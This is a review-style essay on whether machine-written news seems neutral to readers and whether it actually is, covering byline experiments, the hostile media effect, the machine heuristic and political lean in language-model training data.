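# The Perceived and Actual Neutrality of Machine-Written Text

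## What readers judge when they call a text neutral

Machine-written text is any text that a computer program composes, from a two-line weather forecast to an essay on abortion. The best-known programs are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and write new text in answer to a prompt. People call such writing "neutral" in two senses. The first is perceived neutrality, a reader's belief that a text or its author favours no side, which researchers study by showing people texts. The second is the absence of slant, which is a measurable lean towards one political side in a text's words, sources, selection of facts or conclusions. Readers can misjudge slant in either direction, so evidence about their beliefs does not establish how far a text leans.

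### One text with two bylines, two texts with none

In September 2022 several hundred Americans read an article, presented as a USA Today story, that gave three arguments for gun regulation and three against. Only the byline varied. Some readers saw the name of a journalist, Charlie Miller, some saw JAMIE, which the researchers had introduced as the newspaper's AI, and the rest saw both. Everyone then answered questions about the author's bias, such as whether the author opposed gun regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports this experiment and a larger repeat from November 2022.

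Readers saw randomly assigned bylines on the same article. Any difference between the groups' average ratings, beyond chance, must therefore come from the source label, the statement telling readers who or what wrote the text. At least some readers saw a false label, because Miller and JAMIE cannot each have written the whole article alone.

The inference depends on readers noticing the byline. Waddell (2025), in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*, points out that a label cannot trigger beliefs about machines in readers who overlooked it, and that some earlier studies do not report checking whether readers noticed. The gun-regulation researchers did check and excluded everyone who failed, which left 408 of the 507 recruits in the first experiment. If one byline is easier to remember than another, excluding readers who forgot theirs leaves groups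 that are no longer comparable, even if they were randomly assigned. The remaining groups had 151 readers for JAMIE and 125 for Miller, though random assignment can also produce uneven numbers.

*Readers' perception of computer-generated news* (Graefe, Haim and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2014 study in which Clerwall varied the text instead of the label. Each of 46 Swedish students read one of two reports on an American football game, one written by a journalist and the other generated by a program. Neither report had a byline, so any difference in ratings beyond chance must come from the words. Readers can still guess at an author, and a guess could affect their ratings much as a label does. When Clerwall asked the students to guess, they could not tell the journalist's report from the program's.

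Studies that vary the byline on a fixed text measure what readers believe about machine authors, while studies that vary the text without a byline measure how readers respond to the way a particular program writes. An editor needs the first kind to decide whether to disclose that a program wrote a story, and the second to decide whether the program's copy is good enough to print. A machine byline could make any article seem fairer even if the program behind it writes one-sided articles.

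Many experiments compare a journalist's article under the journalist's name with a program's article truthfully labelled as machine-written. This looks more realistic than changing only the label or only the text, but because both change together, researchers cannot tell from the ratings which one mattered. Graefe and Bohlken (2020), who pooled 12 experiments with 4,473 participants in *Automated Journalism*, class such comparisons as merely descriptive. Graefe and colleagues instead varied label and text independently in one experiment. They gave 986 people in Germany a football report and a finance report. Journalists wrote some of the reports and a program generated the others, and the researchers labelled them truthfully for some readers and falsely for others. They could then measure the label's effect by comparing the same article under both labels, and the effect of the words by comparing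 the journalist's and the program's articles under the same label.

### Bias, credibility, trust and accuracy

Whatever the design, researchers must also decide what to ask, and the usual questions are not interchangeable.

Perceived bias is how far a reader believes that a text or its author favours one side, and perceived neutrality is the belief that it favours none. Credibility is how believable a reader finds a text or its source. *Believing in Credibility Measures* (Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes trust, an attitude that rests on prior experience, from credibility, an evaluation made in a particular situation. A subscriber of twenty years may trust a newspaper and still find one of its front pages hard to believe. A text is accurate if what it states about the world is true. Unlike the other terms, accuracy does not depend on the reader.

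Suppose a report on a government's record correctly lists the employment figures for every month in which employment rose, but leaves out the months in which it fell. The report is accurate but favours the governing party. A careful reader who checks the figures will find no mistakes, and may end up more convinced of the report's neutrality than a reader who checked nothing. An article can also be balanced but inaccurate, for example if it gives a new drug's supporters and critics equal space but both rely on the same wrong figure for side effects.

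An author can also be fair and incompetent. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) define a source's bias in terms of the expected difference between its reports and the truth, and its expertise as the correlation between the two, both as perceived by the person judging. Suppose three used cars are worth $4,000, $6,000 and $8,000. A salesman who values them at $5,000, $7,000 and $9,000 has perfect expertise and a bias of $1,000. A disinterested neighbour who guesses $6,500, $5,000 and $6,500 has no bias, because the errors cancel out, but also no expertise, because the guesses don't correlate with the true values. A buyer who knows the salesman's bias can subtract $1,000 to get the right price, but no similar adjustment would correct the neighbour's guesses.

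People do make corrections of this kind. Birnbaum and Stegner asked participants to judge what a car was worth from its standard list price and from the estimate of somebody who had inspected it. This person was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller or independent, and had more or less mechanical skill. The judgements fitted a weighted average:

R = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂(e + b)) / (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

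R is the judged value, s₀ is the participant's initial impression, s₁ is the list price, e is the inspector's estimate, and b is the correction for the inspector's presumed bias. This correction is negative when the inspector is a friend of the seller. The weight w₂ grows with the inspector's expertise. Since w₂ multiplies both e and b, a suspicion of bias changes the judgement more when the inspector is an expert. If readers treat articles as these participants treated price estimates, they will correct most for an author they think is both skilled and partisan.

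Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. Hanimann and colleagues reviewed 259 credibility scales published between 1951 and 2018 and found no agreed definition of credibility. One widely used scale, from Meyer (1988), covers fairness, bias, comprehensiveness, accuracy and trustworthiness, so it treats perceived bias as part of credibility. Graefe and colleagues also included "fair" among their four credibility items. In *Measuring message credibility*, Appelman and Sundar (2016) ask only how accurate, authentic and believable the content is. A reader who thinks the employment report is correct but partisan could give it full marks on Appelman and Sundar's items and poor marks on Meyer's. Whether a label's reported effect on "credibility" is relevant to neutrality therefore depends on how the items are worded.

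Even when asked directly about bias, readers can report more of it in a text as a whole than they can identify in its particular features. Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, showed 102 Americans a newspaper report of a knife attack on Israelis, which she had judged free of evident bias. They reported less bias when they rated specific features, such as the language, facts or omissions, than when they rated the whole article. Those who rated the whole article first then found more bias in the features. Participants could reread the article only while rating its features, so it is hard to tell whether rereading or the narrower questions made the difference.

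### The hostile media effect

Readers' politics also shape their verdicts. The hostile media effect is the tendency of people with strong views to see balanced coverage as biased against their side. In the classic demonstration, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students 36 minutes of American network news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Lebanon, much of it about Israel's responsibility. The students rated the coverage on a scale from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) through 5 (fair) to 9 (strongly biased in Israel's favour). The average rating was 2.9 among pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among pro-Arab students and 3.8 among those with neutral or mixed feelings.

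Part of this gap arose because the two camps perceived the content differently. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16%. But the camps still disagreed about fairness after Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for these differences. A partisan who believes that nearly all the evidence supports one side will regard an even split as a distortion, even while agreeing that the split was even. In both camps, the students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict highest saw the most hostile bias, so ignorance was not the cause.

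Vallone and colleagues had no independent measure of how balanced the footage was. The neutral students' average rating fell on the pro-Israeli side of the midpoint, but the researchers warn against concluding that the coverage favored Israel, because the better-informed neutral students stood about midway between the camps. The experiment establishes that the same footage produced opposite complaints, which the footage alone cannot explain, but not that the coverage was fair. The effect seems to require strong feeling. The same researchers had earlier shown articles about the 1980 presidential campaign to Carter and Reagan supporters after the election, when few of them still cared much, and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Perloff, reviewing some three decades of later work, describes scores of experiments and surveys that extended the effect to other subjects.

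The most useful of these later experiments for understanding machine-written text changed the author. Gunther and Schmitt, in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (2004), gave opposing camps in the dispute over genetically modified food identical information, either as a news story or as a student's essay. Partisans saw the news story as biased against them but did not see the essay that way, and there was some evidence that they read the essay as supporting their own views.

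A student's essay and a news story differ in both author and likely audience size, and Gunther and Liebhart (2006) separated the two factors. The hostile media effect was strong when they attributed an article to a journalist and absent when they attributed the same article to a student. According to Litovsky's account of the work, a small audience was also enough to remove the effect. Litovsky links both findings to partisans' fear that the coverage will win over undecided readers, which a journalist with a national audience seems far more able to do than a student.

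This makes the gun-regulation article a fairly clean test of the author's effect alone, because it appeared in USA Today under every byline and its apparent audience stayed the same size. A machine is neither a journalist nor a student, and how partisans receive its work will depend on what they believe about machines. One such belief is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut that treats whatever a machine makes as objective.

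### From templates to language models

The programs behind machine bylines now include large language models (LLMs) as well as systems that match prewritten phrases to data. In 1970 Glahn described a way to produce weather forecasts by matching such phrases to combinations of wind, rain and temperature. Financial and sports news later used a similar method, because company earnings and match statistics also come in tables. Graefe and Bohlken note that Thomson Financial had been automating earnings stories for nearly a decade when the Associated Press drew wide attention by doing so in 2014. People wrote the phrases and the rules for choosing among them. Graefe and colleagues warn that such a system can still be biased by incomplete data or its programmers' assumptions, but its makers can at least inspect the rules line by line. An LLM composes each sentence without a list of prewritten phrases,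 and can write about gun regulation as readily as about a football result. The Associated Press announced a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023.

An LLM can acquire a lean without anybody intending it. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and positions common in that text tend to become more likely in its output. Developers then train it further on a smaller collection of chosen examples and rated answers, a stage called post-training or fine-tuning. The people who choose and rate can strengthen a lean, weaken it or add another. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data from both stages for several open-source LLMs and classified its politics. Every dataset they examined contained more left-leaning than right-leaning content, and the pre-training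 data held more political text than the post-training data. The models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data. This correlation does not prove that the data caused the models' behaviour. Testing that would require retraining a model on altered data and comparing the results. But the match was already present in most models before post-training and persisted afterwards, which makes pre-training the more likely origin and suggests that fine-tuning did not undo it in these models.

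## Why a machine author seems to have no side

The machine heuristic grew out of a small experiment on reading news at a computer. In *Conceptualizing sources in online news*, Sundar and Nass (2001) gave 48 people the same six stories through an online service and varied only who participants believed had chosen them. Some believed it was news editors, and others believed it was the computer terminal in front of them, other users of the service, or, after a sham selection task, themselves. Participants filled in a paper questionnaire after each story.

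Participants rated the stories higher in quality when they thought the terminal had chosen them than when they thought editors had. But as Waddell points out, the terminal had no such advantage in credibility, liking or representativeness. Later articles sometimes omit this distinction. The gun-regulation researchers, for example, cite the experiment as showing that people find machine-chosen news more credible. The experiment doesn't rule that out either, since it had only about twelve people in each of its four groups and could easily have missed a modest difference in credibility. Participants also preferred stories supposedly picked by other users to those supposedly picked by the terminal.

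### From choosing stories to writing them

*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) offers a general account of how people judge digital media and uses it to explain the terminal's high ratings. MAIN stands for four features of a technology: modality, agency, interactivity and navigability. Each feature supplies cues that trigger mental shortcuts, which lead people to judge quality and then credibility. For example, a live-chat button on a shop's website may suggest good service, and a customer may conclude that the shop's information is good too.

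Agency concerns who or what appears to be the source. Sundar proposed that when the source appears to be a machine, people apply the rule that a machine picks stories objectively and without any ideological leaning. Sundar wrote that this rule was "probably" at work in the 2001 experiment, but this was a conjecture, because the experiment had compared ratings of the stories without establishing what participants believed about machines.

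The rule was also about selecting stories, and researchers have since applied it to machines that write them, where the case for fairness is much weaker. Sundar lists randomness among the qualities that people attribute to machines, and random selection is a respectable reason to expect balance. A program that draws ten stories at random from the day's news will favour neither party on average, although it will pass on any slant that the stories share. But an article can't be written at random, because a person or program has to decide which facts come first, which to leave out and whether to call a crowd protesters or rioters.

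Sundar expected the heuristic to weaken when a machine looks or sounds human. Such a machine triggers a different shortcut, social presence, which leads people to treat it as a companion and apply the rules of ordinary social life. His example was Ramona, an online chatbot that was very good at getting strangers to trust it and talk about themselves. A modern chatbot supplies both kinds of cue, because users know it is a program but it converses like a person. The model therefore doesn't clearly predict whether people will think a chatbot objective, though its prediction is clearer for a newspaper article with "algorithm" in the byline.

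The hope of removing bias by removing the human is much older than computers. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call its nineteenth-century form mechanical objectivity, the ideal of using strict procedures or instruments such as cameras to record nature with as little interference as possible from the scientist's will. One of their examples is Arthur Worthington, a British physicist who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops. The splashes in his published drawings were symmetrical. When he photographed some in the 1890s, they were irregular, and he realised that he had been treating irregular splashes as accidents and drawing an ideal.

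The camera corrected a real bias of Worthington's. But Daston and Galison argue that the ideal was mainly about non-intervention, not likeness. A blurred photograph that nobody has retouched meets that ideal better than an accurate drawing. Readers who trust an article because no human touched it are similarly judging how it was produced, and they may still be wrong about what it contains.

### From the byline to the verdict

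A machine byline can make an article seem fairer in the way Sundar describes only if the reader notices it and it brings to mind the belief that machines lack intentions and ideology. The reader must then apply this belief to the article and, as a result, see less bias in it.

Many readers don't notice who wrote an article. In Waddell's experiment, barely half of those who hadn't been told beforehand could name the author. Some of the rest may have noticed the byline and then forgotten it, and Sundar allows that a mental shortcut can operate without the reader being aware of it.

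Readers who do notice it may not hold the belief, or may hold a different one. *Machine heuristic* (2024) used three surveys, with 1,129 respondents in total, to build a seven-item scale for the heuristic, and found six groups of words that people apply to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Fairness is only one of these, and thinking of machines mainly as efficient gives a reader no reason to think an article impartial. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of machines that moderate online content, distinguishes a positive machine heuristic from a negative one, which is hostile to machines. People who distrusted other humans tended towards the positive one, and fear of AI and political ideology also helped to predict which one a person would use.

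The strength of the belief depends on how researchers word it. Waddell's participants averaged only 2.9 on a seven-point scale of agreement that a story by an algorithm "must be" objective or free of bias, and the machine byline did not significantly raise their agreement. In a 2018 experiment on climate news, participants averaged 4.8 for statements that a robot, compared with a human, has no intentions, is more objective and has no bias. The samples and years also differ, but the wording probably explains much of the gap, since people can easily think a machine is fairer than a journalist without thinking it must be fair.

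Applying the belief to an article means inferring that the text has no slant because its author has no intentions, and this inference is invalid. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too high has no intentions, but it is biased in Birnbaum and Stegner's sense, which depends on a source's errors and not on its motives. A writing program can be biased in the same way if its training data are slanted, and Ceron and colleagues found a slant in the data behind several language models. The program's developers and the newspaper that runs it also have intentions, which they can build into the program or its instructions.

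The inference does hold for some kinds of misconduct. A program that books flights has nothing to gain from stealing a customer's credit card number, so the customer can reasonably worry less about theft by the program than by a human clerk, but has just as much reason to worry about the company that owns it. Similarly, a program with no political goals will not slant an article to promote its own side, as partisans suspect journalists of doing. That removes one source of slant but leaves the others. The rule of thumb that "machines are fairer" could still be right more often than wrong if machine-written articles in fact lean less than journalists' do, but a reader cannot tell from a byline whether they do.

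### Emotion, novelty and perceived bias

The climate experiment tested whether the belief reduces perceived bias by making readers less annoyed. The researchers reasoned that people get annoyed when they suspect an author of trying to sway them, and then see more bias. An author without intentions should annoy them less. The researchers recruited 212 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them an article laid out as a New York Times page, with equal factual support for and against action on climate change. The byline named either a journalist or a news-writing robot. The researchers kept only the 175 people who correctly recalled the type of author.

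Among participants who held the belief strongly, the robot byline reduced emotional involvement by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, once the researchers had separated out the effects of novelty and eeriness. The reduction was 0.43 points at the average level of belief and 0.18 points, too small to distinguish from chance, among those who held it weakly. In a further analysis of the whole sample, participants who were less emotionally involved also perceived less bias. The researchers estimated that the robot byline reduced perceived bias by 0.12 points through lower involvement, with a margin of error that only just excluded zero.

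Participants found the robot author more novel than the journalist. This novelty made them more emotionally involved, which raised perceived bias by about 0.10 points and nearly cancelled the calming effect. Novelty also lowered perceived bias in another way, apparently because people tend to think well of new things. Overall, perceived bias did not differ significantly between the two bylines, and the robot's article scored lower for credibility, at 4.23 against 4.78.

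The human byline in the comparison was Andrew C. Revkin, a name the researchers say they made up. But Andrew Revkin is a real journalist who covered climate change for the New York Times for many years. Some participants may have been reacting to him, which would make it hard to generalise the robot's effect to other reporters.

The 0.12 points come from a mediation analysis, which multiplies the byline's effect on an intermediate variable, here emotional involvement, by the association between that variable and the outcome, perceived bias. Because the researchers assigned bylines at random, they can be fairly confident that the byline changed involvement. But they did not assign emotions at random, so the analysis cannot show whether involvement affected perceived bias or perceived bias affected involvement. A reader may, for example, become angry because an article seems unfair.

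An experiment from 2021 used the same kind of analysis with people who held strong views on abortion. Attributing a story to an AI journalist prompted the machine heuristic, which was associated with less perceived hostility towards the reader's side. The reduction was larger among people with more extreme attitudes, as the theory predicts, because they perceive the most hostility to begin with.

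However, participants saw only a Facebook preview with the headline "8 Key Findings from Newly Released Report on Abortion". The preview contained no arguments, so they could report only what they expected from the article. A partisan who expects a machine to be fair may well change their mind after reading three paragraphs of the other side's case. Waddell adds a problem with the measurements. The intermediate variable was how biased people thought the source was, which the researchers treated as a sign of the heuristic. But people who call an author unbiased will rarely call the author's work biased, so the two answers would go together whether or not anyone was reasoning from a general belief about machines.

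*AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022), by the same researchers, repeated the work with 235 American adults in one experiment and 279 in another. The stories concerned legal abortion and COVID-19 vaccine mandates, and the indirect effect appeared again. This time the researchers also took account of the news organisation, and found that the effect varied with the distance between the source's politics and the reader's, though differently for the two issues. Readers apparently still consider who publishes a machine's work, and partisans who distrust a newspaper have an obvious reason to distrust its software too.

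Readers who think a machine is less biased may still not trust it more. In *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025), an experiment on political news, people rated AI journalists as less biased than human ones but expressed more trust in the humans. One plausible explanation is that readers trust a program less because it has no desire to get the story right, even though it also has no desire to mislead them.

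### When belief predicts the ratings and the label does not

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet that made a factual claim. The claim was accurate for some participants and inaccurate for others, and it appeared in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy, and lower ratings for bias. In the full sample, ratings did not differ significantly between the human and bot profiles.

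Belief in the heuristic can correlate with ratings even if the label has no effect, so the first result does not show that the heuristic was at work. Suppose everyone who believes in the heuristic rates every tweet 5 out of 7 for objectivity, and everyone else rates every tweet 4, whichever profile it comes from. Belief then predicts the ratings perfectly, but changing the label would not change any of them. If the label worked by bringing the belief to mind, belief should predict ratings more strongly for the bot's tweets than for the journalist's.

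Some other trait of the participants could produce both the belief and the ratings. It could be political ideology, which helped to predict attitudes to machines in the content-moderation study and also affects how biased people find the news, or a generally trusting disposition. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements is less likely to be the whole explanation, since believers gave lower ratings for bias. Cause and effect can also be reversed when researchers ask about the belief after the reading, because someone who has just read a sensible tweet from a bot may think better of machines.

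Jung and colleagues did find the difference between the human and the bot that the theory requires among participants who strongly endorsed the heuristic. But this came from a post hoc analysis, one they had not planned before seeing the main results. Any sample can be divided into many subgroups, and some will show a difference by luck. The climate experiment lends the finding some support, because its researchers had predicted that the byline would affect believers more, although they measured emotional involvement. In the gun-regulation experiments, however, the AI byline lowered perceived bias among people with negative or moderate attitudes to AI, but not among its admirers. The results can be reconciled, because liking AI is not the same as thinking it impartial, but a simple explanation in which faith in machines drives the effect does not fit them well.

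Jung and colleagues call their main result the "evanishing effect", meaning that people recognise the label but no longer judge humans and machines differently because of it. That would make sense if AI authors have lost the novelty that mattered in 2018. But a single experiment cannot show a change over time, and this one, with 233 people divided among four versions of the tweet, could have missed a small effect of the label. A more direct test of the heuristic would change people's belief that machines are unbiased, for example by showing randomly chosen participants evidence of politically biased software before they read. If that belief makes a machine byline seem neutral, the byline should have less effect on those participants than on the rest.

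## What readers say when the same text carries an AI label

The best evidence that a machine byline makes a text seem more neutral comes from the two gun-regulation experiments of 2022. Readers thought the author was less biased when the byline named JAMIE, the newspaper's supposed AI, than when it named the journalist Charlie Miller. Several other experiments found no such difference, and readers often trusted the AI less than the human.

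### The gun-regulation experiments

According to *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, JAMIE's byline lowered perceived author bias on a seven-point scale by 0.53 points among 408 readers in September and by 0.38 points among 789 readers in November. These effects are modest compared with the differences between readers. If one reader were picked at random from each group, JAMIE's reader would report less bias than Miller's about six times in ten, compared with five in ten if the byline made no difference.

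The average ratings were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more perceived bias:

| Byline | September 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI (JAMIE) | 3.25 | 2.47 |
| Journalist (Charlie Miller) | 3.78 | 2.82 |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.68 |

All six averages are below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so readers on the whole doubted that the author was biased, even when they thought a journalist had written the article. The AI byline made this already favourable judgment stronger. Ratings of Miller also fell by almost a point between September and November, when the researchers recruited participants somewhat differently. The change in participants apparently affected ratings more than the byline did.

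The joint byline had no significant average effect in either experiment. The researchers suggest that readers may suspect a journalist of using only the AI's more convenient facts, though they did not test this.

It is less clear that the AI byline reduced the hostile media effect. One of the two questions was whether the author opposed gun regulation. A supporter of regulation who answered yes saw the author as hostile, but an opponent who answered yes may have seen the author as someone who agreed with them. The reported analyses combine the two groups, so they show that readers thought JAMIE less partisan, but not that each group felt more fairly treated.

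Each experiment excluded readers who forgot the byline, about a fifth of recruits, which could have distorted the result. The researchers had announced this rule in advance, so they could not have chosen it to suit the results. But people who distrust the press might skim past a journalist's name and notice only an AI's, because it is unusual. More of them would then remain in JAMIE's group than in Miller's, which would make JAMIE look worse. Other patterns of forgetting would make JAMIE look better.

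Even if forgetting was unrelated to readers' views, the rule exaggerates the effect on an ordinary audience. If the byline had no effect on those who forgot it, the average effect on all recruits would have been about 0.43 points in September and 0.29 in November. Ordinary newspaper readers might react even less, because few of them think about authorship as the participants did. Before reading, all participants had answered questions about AI and learned that USA Today used an AI called JAMIE.

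Both experiments also took place before most people had used a chatbot. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Readers who have since seen a chatbot invent a court case or refuse to discuss a politician may view machine objectivity differently.

The researchers report that JAMIE's byline lowered perceived bias by 0.80 and 0.71 points among people with negative attitudes to AI, by 0.49 and 0.39 points among moderates, and not significantly among people with positive attitudes. They had expected people who like AI to respond most strongly. They speculate that sceptics were pleasantly surprised to find an AI writing so professionally.

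But the researchers may have confused AI's sceptics with its admirers. According to the article, participants rated statements such as "Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind" from 1 (agree) to 7 (disagree). A high score would therefore mean a low opinion of AI, yet the researchers treat high scores as positive attitudes and do not mention reversing them. If the scale is printed correctly and nobody reversed the scores, the people who responded to JAMIE were AI's admirers, as the researchers originally predicted. If the printed scale is a mistake, the surprising result stands. The researchers have posted their data, so someone could check.

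The difference between the groups is fragile. The appendix to *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* repeats the analysis, adjusting for trust in USA Today, political orientation and news consumption. With these adjustments, attitudes to AI made no significant difference in either experiment, but JAMIE's byline still had an average effect of 0.47 points in one and 0.33 in the other. The average effect is therefore better supported than any claim about which readers produced it.

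### Two experiments where the label did not reduce bias

Waddell ran a comparable test in July 2023 with 820 Americans, who read articles about the weather or the stock market bylined either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half the articles gave only the figures. The others added a contested interpretation, either that high temperatures were evidence of climate change or that President Biden's policies had lifted the market.

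Participants then rated the article on eleven qualities. Perceived bias averaged 3.11 for the algorithm and 3.22 for the reporter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only two ratings differed significantly, and both favoured the reporter. Authenticity averaged about 4.6 for the algorithm and 5.1 for the reporter, and trustworthiness about 4.7 and 5.0. With eleven comparisons, one or two can look significant by chance, but the difference in authenticity is too large for that to be likely. That difference may still mean little, because some people would call any machine-written article inauthentic regardless of its quality.

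Both differences came from the participants whom Waddell had told about the author before they read the article. Nearly all of them could name the author afterwards, while many of the others could not. So readers trusted the article less when they noticed that it was credited to an algorithm.

The null result for bias is compatible with a small neutrality effect. Waddell's figures imply a margin of error from about 0.34 points less bias for the algorithm to 0.12 points more. They could still be consistent with the 0.38-point reduction from November 2022, which is outside that margin, because roughly a quarter of Waddell's participants did not know who had written their article. If the algorithm's byline lowered perceived bias by 0.38 points among the other three-quarters and had no effect on the rest, the average reduction would be about 0.29 points, which is inside the margin.

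Another difference is that the gun-regulation researchers asked about the author, while Waddell asked about the article. A reader may struggle to imagine an algorithm with views on gun control but still find its article one-sided. The texts matter too. A balanced list of arguments gives a suspicious reader little to object to except the author's motives, whereas an article that credits Biden with a rising stock market contains a claim that many Republicans will reject whoever makes it.

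In *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, Jia and Liu (2021) tested the label on text with an obvious slant. In January 2021 they showed 511 Americans fifteen headlines about Donald Trump, five hostile, five neutral and five favourable. They had used a language model to rewrite real headlines with a different slant, and left its mistakes uncorrected, including "Trump Said That Shouldn't Matter Those State of The Union Ratings". The byline named a staff reporter, an algorithm or both. Participants rated each headline from −5, strongly biased against Trump, to +5, strongly biased in his favour.

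Trump's supporters gave the hostile headlines an average of −2.9 under the reporter's byline and −3.0 under the algorithm's. Trump's opponents gave them −2.0 under both, so the two groups were about one point apart under either byline. With the neutral headlines, the gap was 0.5 points for the reporter and 0.9 for the algorithm. The byline made no statistically significant difference to these gaps, and both were larger under the algorithm's byline, which goes against the idea that an algorithm calms partisans.

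The odd grammar is a weakness of the experiment. Participants may have doubted that a staff reporter had written such headlines, which would have made the human byline an unconvincing alternative to the algorithm. A headline also gives readers far less to judge than an article does. Still, before seeing any headlines, participants rated human reporters at 4.19 for credibility on a seven-point scale, algorithms at 3.75 and the two together at 4.07. Their lower expectations of the algorithm did not change how much bias they saw.

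### Less biased but less trusted

*Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* showed that readers may not trust an AI more even when they think it is less biased. Participants in the experiment also found stories less credible the further an outlet's politics were from their own. So even if an AI byline removes one reason for suspicion, a conservative may still doubt an MSNBC story because of the outlet's politics.

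Waddell's earlier experiment, *Can an Algorithm Reduce the Perceived Bias of News?* (2019), suggests why readers can see less bias in a story without finding it more credible. In it, 612 Americans read stories about two political disputes, including Trump's rejection of the Paris climate agreement. The stories appeared under the name of Fox News or MSNBC, with a human byline, a machine byline or both. Participants who thought they were reading a machine's work saw less bias, which was associated with higher credibility, but they also thought the author was less human, which was associated with lower credibility. Jia and Liu point out that the overall difference in credibility was only marginally significant.

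Liu and Wei found a similar trade-off in a 2019 experiment on refugees, LGBTQ issues and universal healthcare. According to Waddell's summary, readers thought supposedly automated news was more objective but credited human authors with more expertise.

Readers sometimes trust an algorithm less for reasons other than a lack of expertise. In *Does Polarizing News Become Less Polarizing When Written by an AI?*, Wischnewski and Krämer told some of their 508 participants that an article came from an algorithm called AlgoInfo and others that it came from a journalist called Kim Haas. They described both as following the same quality standards. Participants considered the two equally competent but the algorithm less trustworthy. They found the article equally credible under both names.

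That experiment followed up on Wischnewski and Krämer's *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?* (2022). The researchers in that earlier study had hoped that an AI byline would make people more open to opposing arguments. They gave 477 people an article for or against gender-neutral language in German, which is fiercely disputed in Germany. Readers who agreed with the article rated its credibility more than a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than readers who disagreed.

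The AI byline narrowed this gap, but not in the way the researchers had hoped. It lowered credibility when readers agreed with the article and made no significant difference when they disagreed. People with no opinion on the issue rated the articles much as opponents did, which suggests that the original bias came mainly from readers placing too much trust in articles they agreed with. If so, the AI byline did some good by making people less gullible about their own side.

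The 2022 experiment also suggests that beliefs about machines matter. Readers who thought machines were objective and accurate found the article relatively more credible under the AI byline, while readers without that belief favored the human byline. These opposite responses nearly cancelled out, so comparing the bylines alone showed no difference. But Wischnewski and Krämer measured the belief after people read the article, so the article may have influenced the belief instead.

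The follow-up did not reproduce the earlier narrowing of readers' preference for articles they agreed with. That preference was about as strong under the algorithm's byline, AlgoInfo, as under Kim Haas's. The algorithm's byline reduced readers' enthusiasm but not their anger, which fits poorly with the climate researchers' theory about annoyance.

### Whether partisans choose AI news

The gun-regulation experiments provide little evidence that an AI byline would persuade partisans to read news they would otherwise avoid, a benefit for which a newspaper might accept somewhat lower trust. In November the researchers found a statistical link from JAMIE's byline, through lower perceived bias, to greater willingness to share the article with friends and family. They did not find this indirect link in the September experiment. Even in November, participants were no more willing overall to share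 the article under JAMIE's byline (an average of 3.23) than under Miller's (3.26).

*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) uses a conjoint experiment to study news choice directly. In such an experiment, people choose between items that differ in several features. A computer sets the features at random, so researchers can estimate how much each one influences the choice. The method suits news because readers scrolling through a feed see the outlet, headline and number of likes together.

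In September 2024, Zoizner and colleagues showed 2,011 American partisans five pairs of mock Facebook posts each. The posts varied in five ways:

- the outlet, which was Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or an invented outlet called AI News
- the author, who was a named journalist, an AI or not mentioned
- the political slant of the headline
- the issue, which was abortion, immigration, veterans or infrastructure
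- the number of likes, comments and shares.

Half the participants chose the post they found more trustworthy in each pair, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. The same headline could appear with a human or an AI author.

Participants chose posts from an outlet on their own side as more trustworthy 64% of the time, compared with 41% for posts from AI News and 40% for posts from an outlet on the opposing side. When they chose which post to read, the figures were 58%, 45% and 42%. Participants had to reject one post in every pair, so even somebody who trusted all ten would have chosen only five, and the 41% is therefore not the share of Americans who trust AI news.

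These percentages also reflect which combinations the researchers allowed. They never gave AI News a human author, for example, because it supposedly had no human staff. Since participants liked human authors, this could have made AI News look worse than its name alone deserved. To isolate the outlet, the researchers calculated the average marginal component effect, or AMCE:

AMCE(a, b) = average over c of [P(chosen | a, c) − P(chosen | b, c)]

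Here a and b are two outlets, c is a combination of the other features, and P is the probability that participants choose the post. The formula compares posts that differ only in their outlet and averages the result over the other features.

By this measure, an outlet on the reader's own side led AI News by 15 percentage points for trust and 8 for reading. AI News and opposing outlets were trusted about equally. AI News led opposing outlets by 3 points for reading, but the difference was not statistically significant. Zoizner and colleagues had predicted that partisans would prefer AI to the other side, especially on abortion and immigration. They found no such preference on those issues or on less divisive ones, even among people who trusted AI in general.

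Some participants may have rejected AI News because it was unknown. The author line is a better test because it also appeared under familiar outlets. Naming a human author instead of an AI raised the chance that participants would choose a post by 11 points for trust and 10 for reading. Posts that named no author also did better than those that named an AI. When the author line named an AI, partisans still trusted their own side's outlet more, but they no longer preferred to read it.

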